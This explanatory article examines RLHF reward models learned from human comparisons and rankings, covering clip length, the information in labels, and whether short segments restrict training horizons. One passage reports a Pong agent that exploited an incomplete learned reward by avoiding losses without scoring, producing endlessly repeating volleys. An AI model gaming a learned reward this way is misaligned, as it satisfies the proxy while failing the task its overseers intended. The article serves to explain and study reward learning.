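# Reward models learned from human rankings and the finite training horizon

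## How does an agent learn a reward from people's rankings?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A designer usually writes the rule that assigns the reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensors. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the missing rule with people's judgments. In its most common form, people called labelers watch recordings of the agent's behaviour and say which they prefer, a second program learns a reward that explains those preferences, and the agent trains on the learned reward. RLHF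 was first applied to simulated robotics and video games, and became widely known through the chatbot ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats it as one component of post-training, the work developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text.

A recording has to end before anyone can judge it, so people often claim that human ranking restricts training to a finite number of time steps. Whether this follows depends on how preferences become rewards and on which length of time the claim is about.

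### States, returns and values

In a small test problem from *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), a robot starts in the lower left corner of a four-by-four grid and should get to the upper right. At each time step it moves one square in one of four directions, or stays where it is if it walks into a wall. The square it occupies is the state and the move is the action. A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing an action in each state. One run of the robot produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to end, and any contiguous part of a trajectory is a segment.

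Now add a reward: 1 for the move that brings the robot into the far corner, 0 for every other move, with the run ending on arrival. The return of a trajectory $\tau$ is its total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}\,r(s_h,a_h)$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $r(s_h,a_h)$ is the reward for taking action $a_h$ in state $s_h$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1. The shortest route takes six moves. With $\gamma=0.9$ it has a return of $0.9^5\approx0.59$, while a robot that wanders and arrives on its tenth move gets $0.9^9\approx0.39$. With $\gamma=1$ both runs have a return of 1, so the robot has no reason to hurry. With $\gamma=0$ only the immediate reward counts, so the robot has no reason to head for the corner until it is one move away.

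The value function gives the return that the agent can expect from a state onward if it follows a given policy. For a robot that always takes the shortest route, a square next to the goal has a value of 1, a square two moves away 0.9, and the starting square 0.59. Squares closer to the goal have higher values even though nearly every move earns no reward, because value also counts the rewards that come later.

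None of this requires the run to end. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the return is well defined for infinite $H$ as long as $\gamma<1$. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever, discounted at 0.9, adds up to 10. Lambert writes that for tasks without a natural end, researchers often let the horizon go to infinity and rely on the discount factor to keep the sum finite. An endless training horizon is ordinary when the reward is known, and the question is whether anything changes when the reward comes from people who compare recordings.

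### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on simulated robots and seven Atari games without showing them the task's own reward. Their system trains two neural networks, the policy and a reward model. The reward model assigns a number to each observation and action. An observation is what the agent perceives of the state, such as the picture on the screen in a game. Training repeats the following loop.

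1. The agent runs its current policy and produces trajectories. At the start the policy is random.
2. The system draws segments from these trajectories and picks pairs to show. It keeps several reward models at once, normally three, each fitted to a different random sample of the labels. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as the labelers will see and keeps those on which the models disagree most.
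3. A labeler watches the two segments as short clips, one to two seconds long, and chooses the better one, or answers "tie" or "can't tell". The system throws away the "can't tell" answers and stores the others as triples $(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)$: the two segments, and a weight $\mu$ that is all on the preferred segment, or half on each after a tie.
4. The system adjusts the reward models to fit all the labels in store.
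5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that it collects more predicted reward, just as it would with a reward from the environment. The changed policy then produces the next trajectories.

These processes run at the same time and pass data to each other. The rule for picking pairs is the weakest part. Its designers call it a crude approximation, and on some tasks the agent did worse with it than with randomly picked pairs.

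People provide labels most often at the start of training, but they need to continue throughout because the agent's behaviour changes and takes it into situations that the early labels do not cover. When Christiano and colleagues fitted the reward model only to labels from the start of training, the model for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes captured only part of the true reward. The agent maximised that part by learning to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same events.

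The method required little human effort. Contractors gave 700 labels for a robotics task and 5,500 for a game, over a total of between half an hour and five hours. The system also learned behaviour for which no reward existed. A simulated one-legged hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. The labelers saw less than 1% of the agent's experience, and the reward model scored the rest.

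### From preferences to numbers

A label tells which segment someone preferred and not by how much, so the reward model needs an assumption that connects numbers to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Christiano and colleagues apply it to the reward summed over each segment:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

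The left side is the predicted probability that the labeler prefers segment 1, and $\hat r$ is the reward model's output for one observation $o_t$ and one action $a_t$. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the two sums, the fraction simplifies to $1/(1+e^{-(S_1-S_2)})$, the logistic function of their difference. Chess ratings are used in the same way to predict the chance that one player beats another from the difference between their ratings.

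Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 3 in the first segment and 1 in the second. The difference is 2, so the predicted probability that the labeler prefers the first segment is $1/(1+e^{-2})\approx0.88$. Sums of 13 and 11 would give the same probability.

Fitting means choosing $\hat r$ so that the probabilities match the labels. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{loss}(\hat r)=-\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)}\Big(\mu(1)\log\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]+\mu(2)\log\hat P[\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1]\Big)$$

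In the example, the loss increases by $-\ln 0.88\approx0.13$ if the labeler picks the segment with the higher sum, by about 2.13 if they pick the other one, and by 1.13 if they call a tie. A confident wrong prediction therefore adds far more to the loss than a confident right one, so training adjusts the model until large errors are rare. Because people sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that a response is random. This lowers the predicted probability from 0.88 to about 0.84 and caps every prediction at 0.95.

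The system learns a reward for each step, even though the loss depends only on sums over segments. Each label pushes up the predicted reward of every step in the preferred segment equally and pushes down that of every step in the other. The system therefore can't learn from a single comparison which step decided the labeler's choice. It needs many comparisons, in which the steps that labelers like appear repeatedly in the segments they prefer.

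The formula contains no discount factor, which Christiano and colleagues interpret as treating the labeler as indifferent to when things happen within a clip. They add that explicit discounting would also have been reasonable, and Kaufmann and colleagues include a discount factor in their version of the sum. The formula also depends only on the difference between the two segments' total rewards. If the segments are equally long, adding the same constant to every step's reward changes no prediction, so the comparisons leave the overall level of the reward undetermined, and the system rescales its output to an average of zero.

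The reward model learns to predict which of two segments a person will prefer, but the agent is then trained to maximize the sum of the model's outputs over a different and usually longer stretch of behavior. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that this mismatch may lead to suboptimal policies.

### Rankings of more than two

Labelers can also rank several recordings. A ranking of $K$ items contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so ranking four recordings yields six comparisons and ranking ten yields 45. The simplest method is to feed all the pairs into the Bradley-Terry loss as if the labeler had judged each pair separately.

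They are not quite separate, since a person who ranks A above B and B above C has no choice left about A and C. The Plackett-Luce model treats the ranking as a whole. It pictures the labeler as picking the best of all the items, then the best of those that remain, and so on down. If $S_1,\dots,S_K$ are the summed rewards in the order of the ranking, its probability is

$$P(1\succ2\succ\dots\succ K)=\prod_{i=1}^{K}\frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K}e^{S_j}}$$

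and the loss is again minus the logarithm. Take three segments with sums 3, 1 and 0, ranked in that order. The chance that the top one comes first is about 0.84, the chance that the next then beats the last is 0.73, and the product is 0.617. Multiplying the three pairwise probabilities gives 0.613. The numbers differ because the pairwise version leaves some probability for circular answers, which a ranking rules out. For two items the models coincide. Neither formula sets any upper limit on how many steps the sums may run over, though someone has to watch all $K$ recordings to their end.

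### Where the method came from

Learning from people's scores is older than learning from their comparisons. In TAMER, which Lambert lists as one of the first systems close to modern RLHF, people scored an agent's actions as it acted. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the comparison-based approach to 2011, when two groups introduced it independently. Weiwei Cheng and colleagues ranked the actions available in a state, running the current policy to the end after each one. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag ranked whole policies.

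Akrour and colleagues were working on swarm robots, small machines whose joint behaviour a person can recognise as good but can hardly demonstrate. In their procedure, the robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks the run among all the earlier ones, a program fits a score to the ranking, and the robot searches for a new policy that scores well and differs from the old ones. Instead of using a probability model, they required each better run to score above each worse one by a fixed margin, with a penalty for violations. They described a run by the share of time the robot spent in each of several hundred typical combinations of sensor and motor readings. The score was a weighted sum of those shares, which amounts to an average of per-step rewards. In a maze task, the robot reached its target after 39 demonstrations on average, against 140 when the search used the expert's preferences directly.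 However, the expert was a written rule that favoured whichever run got closer to the goal or reached it sooner.

A year later, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) reduced the number of questions the expert had to answer. The expert only compared each new run with the best so far, and the program chose each run by how useful the expert's answer was likely to be. After about 15 comparisons, the agent performed as well as a method that had started from an expert's demonstration, both on a simulated cancer treatment and on getting a car to the top of a hill. Here too, a rule gave the answers in place of a human expert.

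Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, objected that judging runs long enough to estimate where a robot spends its time demands a lot of an expert. They instead asked the expert to compare pairs of short snippets that began in the same state. Snippets were 10 steps long in three of the four test problems and 300 steps long, or a few seconds of riding, in a bicycle simulation with a very fine time scale. Their method assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the snippet closer to what that policy would have done. It did not fit a reward. The experiments again used an automated expert.

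Christiano and colleagues took their basic approach from APRIL and its successor, and their use of short segments from Wilson and colleagues. They added real labelers and deep neural networks. They dropped the shared starting state because they could not reset their environments at will, and acknowledged that this makes the comparisons harder to interpret. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's work did, using less than ten times as much human time.

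### What "horizon" can mean

In the 2011 paper, Akrour and colleagues consider only policies with a finite time horizon $H$, which they define as the number of time steps for which the robot demonstrates each candidate policy (16 in the grid, 2,000 in the maze). The robot runs for $H$ steps, and the expert watches and the score covers the same number. Under these definitions, the claim that ranking restricts training to finitely many steps is true. Later work uses four separate numbers in place of $H$.

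A segment is the part of a run that a labeler sees. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, segments lasted 15 to 60 steps in the robotics tasks and 25 steps in the Atari games. An episode is the agent's full run before it restarts, and it can be much longer. Wilson and colleagues write $K$ for the segment length and $T$ for the episode length, and they expect $K$ to be much smaller than $T$.

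The discount factor $\gamma$ sets a third length, the span over which future reward still carries weight. A convenient measure of this span is the sum of the weights $1,\gamma,\gamma^2,\dots$, which equals $1/(1-\gamma)$. Christiano and colleagues trained their robots with $\gamma=0.995$ and their game players with $\gamma=0.99$, giving spans of about 200 and 100 steps. In the games, the agent therefore weighed reward over a span about four times as long as any clip that a labeler saw.

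Finally, consequences unfold over a period that no setting controls, and that period can outlast both the segment and the episode. In APRIL's cancer problem, the agent chose a drug dose each month for twelve months, and the simulated expert preferred whichever course ended with the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity. The segment and the episode were both twelve steps long. A course that kept the tumour small until month twelve but let it return in month fifteen would have ranked as a success.

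The claim about finite training could refer to the segment, the episode or the discount span. It is trivially true for the segment, and true for the episode wherever people rank whole runs. For the discount span, it does not follow from the formulas, since a reward for single steps can be summed over any number of steps. Wilson and colleagues say their approach also applies to infinite-horizon problems, although they evaluated it only on episodes that end. Akrour and colleagues define the return in APRIL as an infinite discounted sum, but the score they fitted described runs that stopped after at most 1,000 steps. Whether the learned reward still favors the right behavior when an agent sums it far beyond the segment depends on what the labelers took into account. For consequences that arrive after the clip has ended, they can only go by what they already know or guess about the task.

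## Why can labelers only compare short stretches of behaviour?

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) define a person's goals over infinite trajectories, but observe that these contain too much data for a human to process. Labelers can therefore compare only finite pieces, whatever the training horizon.

This principle doesn't limit how long the pieces may be, so a labeler could watch an hour of behaviour, or a day. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) gives the example of autonomous driving, where a person would struggle to compare trajectories that last for hours. Labelers' limited time keeps the pieces much shorter than that.

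### How long a clip should be

Christiano and colleagues' Atari agents trained for 50 million time steps. Watching all of that training at the clips' speed of about 15 steps per second would take more than 900 hours. Contractors instead compared pairs of clips, spending 3 to 5 seconds on each pair on average. Christiano and colleagues estimate that five hours of this work costs about 36 US dollars at the minimum wage. The computing for the same training run cost about 25 dollars.

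Labelers could compare clips quickly because their instructions used criteria that are visible in a clip of one or two seconds. For the one-legged hopping robot, they were told to choose the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to use height to break ties. For the games, contractors played each game for five minutes before comparing clips, since it is often hard to tell from short clips what a game is about.

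Christiano and colleagues chose the clip length based on how long labelers took to answer. With very short clips, labelers needed a while just to understand the situation, so shortening the clips further lost information and saved little time. With longer clips, the answering time grew roughly in proportion to the length. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame, so the extra time was better used on a new pair. The researchers therefore tried to use the shortest clips for which the answering time was still proportional to the length.

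They also tested single-frame segments on the robotics tasks. With the same number of labels, performance differed greatly between single frames and longer segments, and they concluded that single frames would need significantly more comparisons to give the same results. A program supplied the labels in this test, so the difference can't come from people finding still pictures confusing. In the games, which people judged, longer clips were often easier to compare because they gave more context.

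Clips can be too short for a person to judge even when they contain enough information. In the game Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suggest this may be because short clips of the game are confusing and hard to evaluate. When a program with access to the true reward labeled clips of the same length, the agent eventually did about as well as one trained on the true reward. This fits their explanation, but the result with human labels comes from a single run, and contractors' mistakes and inconsistencies could also have contributed to the agent's failure.

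Researchers who use human labelers on robotics tasks still show clips of this length. The clips in *CLARIFY* (2025) lasted 1.5 seconds, and those in *STAIR* (2025) lasted one or two. In both cases the researchers did the labeling and knew the tasks well. For people who label their own emotional reactions to videos, *PREFAB* (2026) sets a minimum of five seconds, partly because viewers generally need at least three to grasp the context of a scene. Labelers who have seen the same simulated robot hundreds of times presumably don't need that time.

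### What five hours of labeling buys

Akrour's group had asked for preferences between whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues' comparison of the two approaches implies that each answer in their own study took less than a tenth as long, though this is a rough estimate because the expert in APRIL, the Akrour group's method, was simulated.

A labeler who takes 4 seconds to compare each pair of 1.7-second clips can make 4,500 comparisons in five hours. If the labeler instead watches pairs of five-minute trajectories one after the other, each pair takes ten minutes, so the same five hours allow only 30 comparisons, with no time left to think. Playing the two trajectories side by side raises this to 60. The 4,500 pairs of clips contain four and a quarter hours of video, close to the five hours in 30 pairs of trajectories, but they yield 150 times as many comparisons.

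The number of answers matters because a choice between two recordings conveys at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss, however long they are. The five hours therefore yield at most 4,500 bits with clips and 30 with long trajectories. Allowing "tie" as a third answer raises the limit per comparison to $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits.

Real answers convey less than the limit because people make mistakes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of language-model responses and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, but in only 59% of those where they had first called one response slightly better. If preferences are stable and errors are independent, 68% agreement means that each judgment has a 20% chance of being wrong. A two-way choice with that error rate conveys at most 0.28 bits.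 *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a similar figure, 0.33 bits, for a perceptual task with known correct answers. The choices in that task conveyed almost nothing about how large the difference was.

Longer segments don't automatically make an answer more informative. Over many steps, the difference between the two sums in the Bradley-Terry model can become so large that the answer is nearly certain in advance, and a certain answer says little about the rewards of single steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) works this out for a related kind of label, a yes or no for each segment whose probability is a logistic function of the segment's total reward. A run of $H$ steps is split into $m$ equal segments, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step. The bounds on how much reward the agent loses while learning then depend on

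$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

For $H=100$ and $r_{\max}=0.1$, this factor is about 148 if the labeler judges the whole run at once and 1.65 if they judge ten segments. When labelers report the summed reward as a number, the number of segments has little effect, so the problem comes from reducing a long stretch of behaviour to a yes or no. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) finds the same exponential growth with segment length in a more general setting.

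There is also a cost to very short segments, because more of what matters happens after they end and the labeler has to guess it. Assmus and colleagues put the two effects into one formula. They fix the total number of steps $N$ that the labeler watches, so segments of length $L$ give $N/2L$ pairs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in estimating how good a policy is on such segments is at most

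$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\log(2/\delta)}{N}}+\gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

where $\nu$ is the largest error in the labeler's guess about what follows a segment. The first term grows with $L$ because longer segments mean fewer of them. The second shrinks because the guess concerns a later and more heavily discounted future. If the labeler watches twice as much, $L$ can double without any change in the first term, so a larger budget favours longer segments. Assmus and colleagues saw this pattern on a simulated running robot when they tried lengths from 5 to 40 steps with six budgets. A program played the labeler and answered each question 50 times, so the experiment doesn't show how people's accuracy changes with length.

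### What a ranking adds

Ranking several recordings yields more information per recording than comparing two at a time. Nine recordings can be ranked in $9!=362{,}880$ orders, so a ranking conveys at most $\log_2 9!\approx18.5$ bits, or about two bits per recording, compared with half a bit when the labeler watches two recordings for each answer. The total is less than one bit for each of the 36 pairs because many of the pairwise results follow from the others.

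The gain from ranking isn't enough to make long trajectories competitive with short clips. In five hours a labeler can watch sixty five-minute trajectories. Six rankings of nine trajectories would convey at most 111 bits, and a single ranking of all sixty would convey at most 272. Akrour and colleagues' expert kept a single ranking of this kind. The short clips allowed up to 4,500 bits.

Ranking also depends on memory. In *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out that a labeler must remember two trajectories even to compare a pair, and that judging several at once is harder. They have labelers compare only pairs, but reuse the clips. Each new clip is compared with either the previous one or the best so far, and the system fills in the pairs whose results follow from earlier answers. On average, each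 answer yields about 1.39 pairs when the comparison is with the previous clip and 2 when it is with the best so far. For $N$ answers, the labeler sees $N+1$ clips instead of $2N$.

The extra pairs gave the reward model more to train on, but they contain no new information about the labeler, and a mistaken answer can produce further mistaken pairs. Participants were most satisfied when comparing each new clip with the best so far, which they rated 3.93 out of 5, compared with 3.00 for comparisons with the previous clip and 2.20 for ordinary pairs. They told Hwang and colleagues that comparing each clip with their favourite was convenient.

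Asking about every pair avoids such inferences but quickly tires people. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) tested ways to set up an assistive robot, and comparing every pair required 153 comparisons. The researchers stopped each participant after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue, so finishing would have required an answer about every 12 seconds.

### What happens when the items get longer

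Studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm that labeling time grows with length, though many of them concern text or other kinds of judgment. The annotators for *RoboGaze* (2026) marked events in videos of robots. One pass took about 24 times as long as the video, and a minute-long clip took five to six times as long as a ten-second one. Clips of over forty seconds made up 14% of the total but took nearly half of the labeling time. Marking events to a tenth of a second is much slower than picking the better of two clips, but the time rises with length in much the same way as in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that labelers' response times correlate strongly with the length of the text they read.

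Whole stories take longer to compare. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators took a median of 5.2 minutes per pair, a rate of about 58 comparisons in five hours. Agreement among them was still low, though differences in taste may explain this just as well as the length of the stories does.

People also skip some of the material. In *VideoDiff* (2025), participants answered questions that required comparing several versions of a video. They took 74 seconds per question with an ordinary interface and 38 seconds with a tool that lined up the differences. Five participants guessed after watching the first few videos, and three who skipped through the footage missed an object that appeared only briefly. Skimming mattered less in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), where annotators looked at about 58% of the words in the texts they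 compared. Those who agreed with each other had read no more of the text than those who disagreed. Labelers who skim recordings of an agent could miss the decisive event, such as a collision that lasts half a second in a five-minute run.

Comparisons also become harder when the two options are close in quality. In human tests for *S-EPOA* (2024), labels matched the true reward less often as the difference in return between two segments shrank. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports that experts comparing long written answers agreed less when the systems were close in quality. A longer segment takes more time to watch, but it can be easier to judge if it lets a small difference build up.

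### Ratings and easier questions

Labelers can spend less time watching if they rate recordings one at a time. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) trained reward models on labels such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Eight people rated segments of simulated robot behaviour, each choosing how many levels to use, from 4 to 12. One rating on such a scale conveys at most 2 to 3.6 bits, while a comparison conveys one bit and requires two recordings. The participants' ratings conveyed less than this maximum because they used the levels unevenly and sometimes gave a level to only one segment. They reported an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but no group made comparisons, so the study can't show that rating is less work.

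Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) supports this with a small study, in which eight participants agreed with each other more when they compared image captions than when they rated them, though they were not significantly faster. Ratings may therefore offer more information per recording but produce more disagreement about what the levels mean.

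Others keep comparisons and try to ask better questions. The system in *DAPPER* (2025) looks for pairs of behaviours that people can tell apart. When the difference exceeded a threshold, every participant could distinguish them every time. *Comparing Comparisons* proposes showing two pairs and letting the labeler answer the easier one. The choice of pair also gives some indication of how strong the preference is. The researchers expect this to reduce mental effort, but the labeler may have to watch four recordings. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), researchers told twelve participants which feature of the task each question was meant to clarify. The learned reward was better after ten questions, though some participants felt constrained by focusing on one feature.

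Researchers still choose the clip length by trial and error. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) suggest letting labelers adjust the length as they work, or letting the agent choose shorter or longer clips depending on how detailed an answer it needs.

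## Does judging short segments force training to be short?

Judging short segments forces training to be short if the reward model can score only complete trajectories. If the model scores single steps, the agent can add up those scores over a run of any length, even if people compared only short segments. Most preference-based systems for control tasks score single steps, so the answer usually depends on whether the value of a long run is the sum of the values of its steps.

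### When only a complete run has a score

Some goals apply to a run as a whole. For example, a delivery round is good if it visits every house exactly once, which can't be judged from any single step. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) allows for such goals. Its episodes always last $H$ steps, and each trajectory $\tau$ has a reward $r(\tau)$ between 0 and $H$ that need not be a sum of per-step rewards. Labelers compare two trajectories, and their choices depend on the difference between the rewards, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

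Their algorithm works without a reward model. It makes a small random change to the policy, generates trajectories from the old and changed policies, and asks several people to compare each pair. It estimates the difference in reward from the share of people who prefer the changed policy's trajectory. After averaging over many pairs, it moves the policy towards the change if it helped and away from it if it hurt.

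People compare trajectories of $H$ steps, and the policy is a set of $H$ rules, one for each step. Nothing specifies what the agent should do at step $H+1$ or how good a longer trajectory would be. Raising $H$ is possible, but Zhang and Ying's guarantee requires the number of answers per pair to grow with the square of $H$, so doubling the length of the runs means asking about four times as many people about each pair.

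Suppose labelers have compared delivery rounds of 100 steps, and a designer wants to train on runs of 1,000. The designer could split the long run into ten pieces and add up their scores, but that assumes the run's value is the sum of its pieces' values. Here it isn't, since each piece could be a perfect round while the whole run visits every house ten times. A neural network that accepts sequences of any length would return a score for the whole run, but that score would be untested because labelers have not compared runs that long. The agent can train only on lengths at which the scores are reliable, which in practice are roughly the lengths people have compared.

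Whether training has to be short depends more on the form of the reward model than on the length of the recordings. Akrour's group fitted their 2011 score to rankings of whole runs, but the score averaged per-step rewards, so it could in principle be applied to runs longer than those ranked.

### When every step has a score

Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari agents on what was in effect one continuous episode, even though labelers judged clips of only 25 steps. They could do this because their reward model scored single steps. The games still restarted, but the system hid lost lives and finished games from the agents to avoid giving away information about the task.

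In the games, the discount factor was 0.99, so rewards at least 25 steps ahead, beyond the length of one segment, carried $0.99^{25}\approx78\%$ of the total weight in the discounted sum the agent maximised. For the simulated robots, the discount factor was 0.995, and the share beyond one segment was between 74% and 93%, depending on segment length.

This shows that training can extend far beyond a segment, but not that the result will be what people want. It will be only if the value of a run is additive, meaning that it equals the sum, discounted or not, of rewards that each depend only on the current state and action. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes this within a segment, and training extends the assumption to the whole run.

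Christiano and colleagues' instructions encouraged contractors to judge in this way. Contractors had to consider only what happened in the clip and ignore how the agent had got into its situation, so an agent earned no credit for having more lives left. If the agent was already dead when a clip began, contractors could treat its performance as average.

Additive rewards can produce some rankings that seem to require judging a clip as a whole. In one robotics task, an arm had to keep its tip close to a red dot, and contractors had to rank staying at an intermediate distance above being near for a while and far for a while. A reward of minus the squared distance produces the same ranking. A tip at distance 0 for one step and distance 2 for the next gets $0-4=-4$, while a tip at distance 1 for both steps gets $-1-1=-2$.

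### Consequences that come late

Suppose a household robot runs for 100 steps and labelers see 10 steps at a time. At step 20 the robot leaves a tap running, and at step 70 the floor floods. A labeler who watches steps 15 to 24 may see nothing wrong. Another labeler who watches steps 66 to 75 dislikes the flood, and after enough comparisons the reward model assigns a low reward, say $-10$, to the moment the floor floods.

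Reinforcement learning then lowers the value of the state just before the flood, because a bad reward follows it, then the value of the state before that, and so on until leaving the tap running has a lower value than turning it off. No labeler needs to know what caused the flood. With a discount factor of 0.99, the flood counts for $-10\times0.99^{50}\approx-6.1$ at step 20, which is easily enough to influence the agent's choice. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would count for only $-0.05$. The discount factor, rather than the length of the clips, determines how far back the penalty reaches.

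Short segments do cause trouble when value depends on a combination of events and the state doesn't record the earlier ones. Suppose the robot can pick up a key at step 30 and open a chest at step 70, and the chest is worth something only if the robot has the key. No 10-step segment contains both events. But if the state records whether the robot is holding the key, a single step shows whether it opened the chest with the key or without it. The reward model can then give the two cases different rewards, and reinforcement learning teaches the robot to pick up the key first.

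If the state doesn't record whether the agent has the key, the reward model can't distinguish opening the chest with the key from opening it without. More comparisons won't help, because no sum of single-step rewards fits the intended values. Let $x$ be the reward for picking up the key and $y$ the reward for opening the chest. Either step alone should be worth 0, so $x=0$ and $y=0$. The two together should be worth 1, but $x+y=0$.

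Other harms occur after the episode ends. The robot might move so jerkily that a joint would wear out by step 150, but every run stops at step 100. No clip can show the joint failing, and a higher discount factor makes no difference because the agent never experiences the failure either. The reward reflects this harm only if labelers foresee it and mark down the jerky movement itself. Labelers who follow Christiano and colleagues' instruction to judge only what they witness would leave it out.

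### Two tasks that short segments can't tell apart

Even when value is additive and every consequence appears in some segment, comparisons of short segments can leave the best behaviour undetermined. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves this with a small example, which can be pictured as a building with two exits. The agent starts in a room with a fast exit, which gives a reward of −3 and ends the run at once. It can also leave through a second room, which takes two ordinary steps. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1 in one version of the task and −2 in the other. Rewards are not discounted.

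| | Ordinary steps cost 1 | Ordinary steps cost 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast exit | −3 | −3 |
| Way through the second room | −2 | −4 |
| Best way out | Second room | Fast exit |
| Ranking of single steps | Ordinary steps tie, and all beat the fast exit | Ordinary steps tie, and all beat the fast exit |
| Ranking of the two ways out as two-step segments | Second room wins | Fast exit wins |

Suppose labelers compare single steps by their reward and never make a mistake. They give the same answers in both versions, so even unlimited comparisons can't show which version is true. A reward model could learn a penalty of 2 for ordinary steps when the true penalty is 1. It would match every label, but the agent would still leave through the wrong exit.

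Two-step segments solve the problem because a labeler can compare the whole route through the second room with the fast exit. The fast exit takes only one step, so its segment needs an idle step with a reward of 0 after the run ends. Without idle steps, the fast exit could appear only after an ordinary step. That segment would total $-4$ in one version of the task and $-5$ in the other, so it would rank below two ordinary steps, which total $-2$ and $-4$ respectively.

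The same trick works for any fixed segment length. For segments of $L$ steps, Knox and colleagues put $L$ rooms on the long way out, so that it takes $L+1$ steps, one more than a segment can hold. Let the fast exit cost $F$ and each ordinary step cost $x$. The long way is better if $(L+1)x<F$, but labelers can compare the fast exit with at most $L$ ordinary steps. As long as $Lx<F$, they always prefer the ordinary steps, and their rankings are the same for both of these ranges:

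$$0<x<\frac{F}{L+1}\quad\text{(long way best)},\qquad \frac{F}{L+1}<x<\frac{F}{L}\quad\text{(fast exit best)}$$

The paper gives a different bound for the tasks where the fast exit is best. This is apparently a misprint, because that bound would rank $L$ ordinary steps below the fast exit and so change the labels.

Suppose segments are ten steps long, the fast exit carries a penalty of 110, and each ordinary step carries a penalty of either 9 or 10.5. Ten ordinary steps then total 90 or 105, so labelers prefer them to the fast exit in both cases. But the long way out takes eleven steps, which total 99 or 115.5, so it is the better exit if the penalty per step is 9 and the worse one if it is 10.5.

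Longer segments make such a confusion less likely. With single-step segments and a penalty of 3 for the fast exit, the fast exit is best but the rankings fail to show it whenever the penalty for an ordinary step is between 1.5 and 3. With ten-step segments and a penalty of 110 for the fast exit, this happens only when the penalty for an ordinary step is between 10 and 11. The argument also assumes error-free labels. Real labelers make more mistakes on close calls, so their mistakes give the reward model some information about the size of a difference.

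### Experiments with segments of 1 to 20 steps

Knox and colleagues also tested how segment length affects learning. They generated dozens of grid tasks, with 15 to 150 squares each, in which an agent loses reward with each move and tries to reach a goal without entering a failure square. For each task, they produced segments of random moves and had a program compare them, giving 3 to 3,000 labels. They then checked how often the learned reward led to a nearly optimal policy.

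In one set of experiments, the program labeled the segment with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the segment, as preferred. Longer segments clearly helped when the labels were error-free. Knox and colleagues measured the correlation between segment length and success with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and averages 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.80 across the different numbers of labels. When the labels contained random errors generated by the Bradley-Terry model, the correlation was 0.51 and the improvement was smaller.

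In another set, the program judged segments by regret, or how far the actions fell short of the best available ones. Segment length then made little difference. With error-free labels, the correlation was 0.25 and not statistically significant. With random errors, it was 0.47, but the improvement was minor. The example of the building with two exits suggests that this is because a labeler who judges by regret can distinguish the two versions from single steps. Taking the fast exit is a mistake when ordinary steps carry a penalty of 1 and the right choice when the penalty is 2. But the labeler has to know which exit is best, which the program could calculate exactly.

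When the labels were error-free, judging by regret gave better results than judging by partial return for segments of up to six steps. At 20 steps the two performed similarly, and partial return was sometimes slightly better. Longer segments can therefore make up for much of what labelers miss when they consider only the rewards within a segment.

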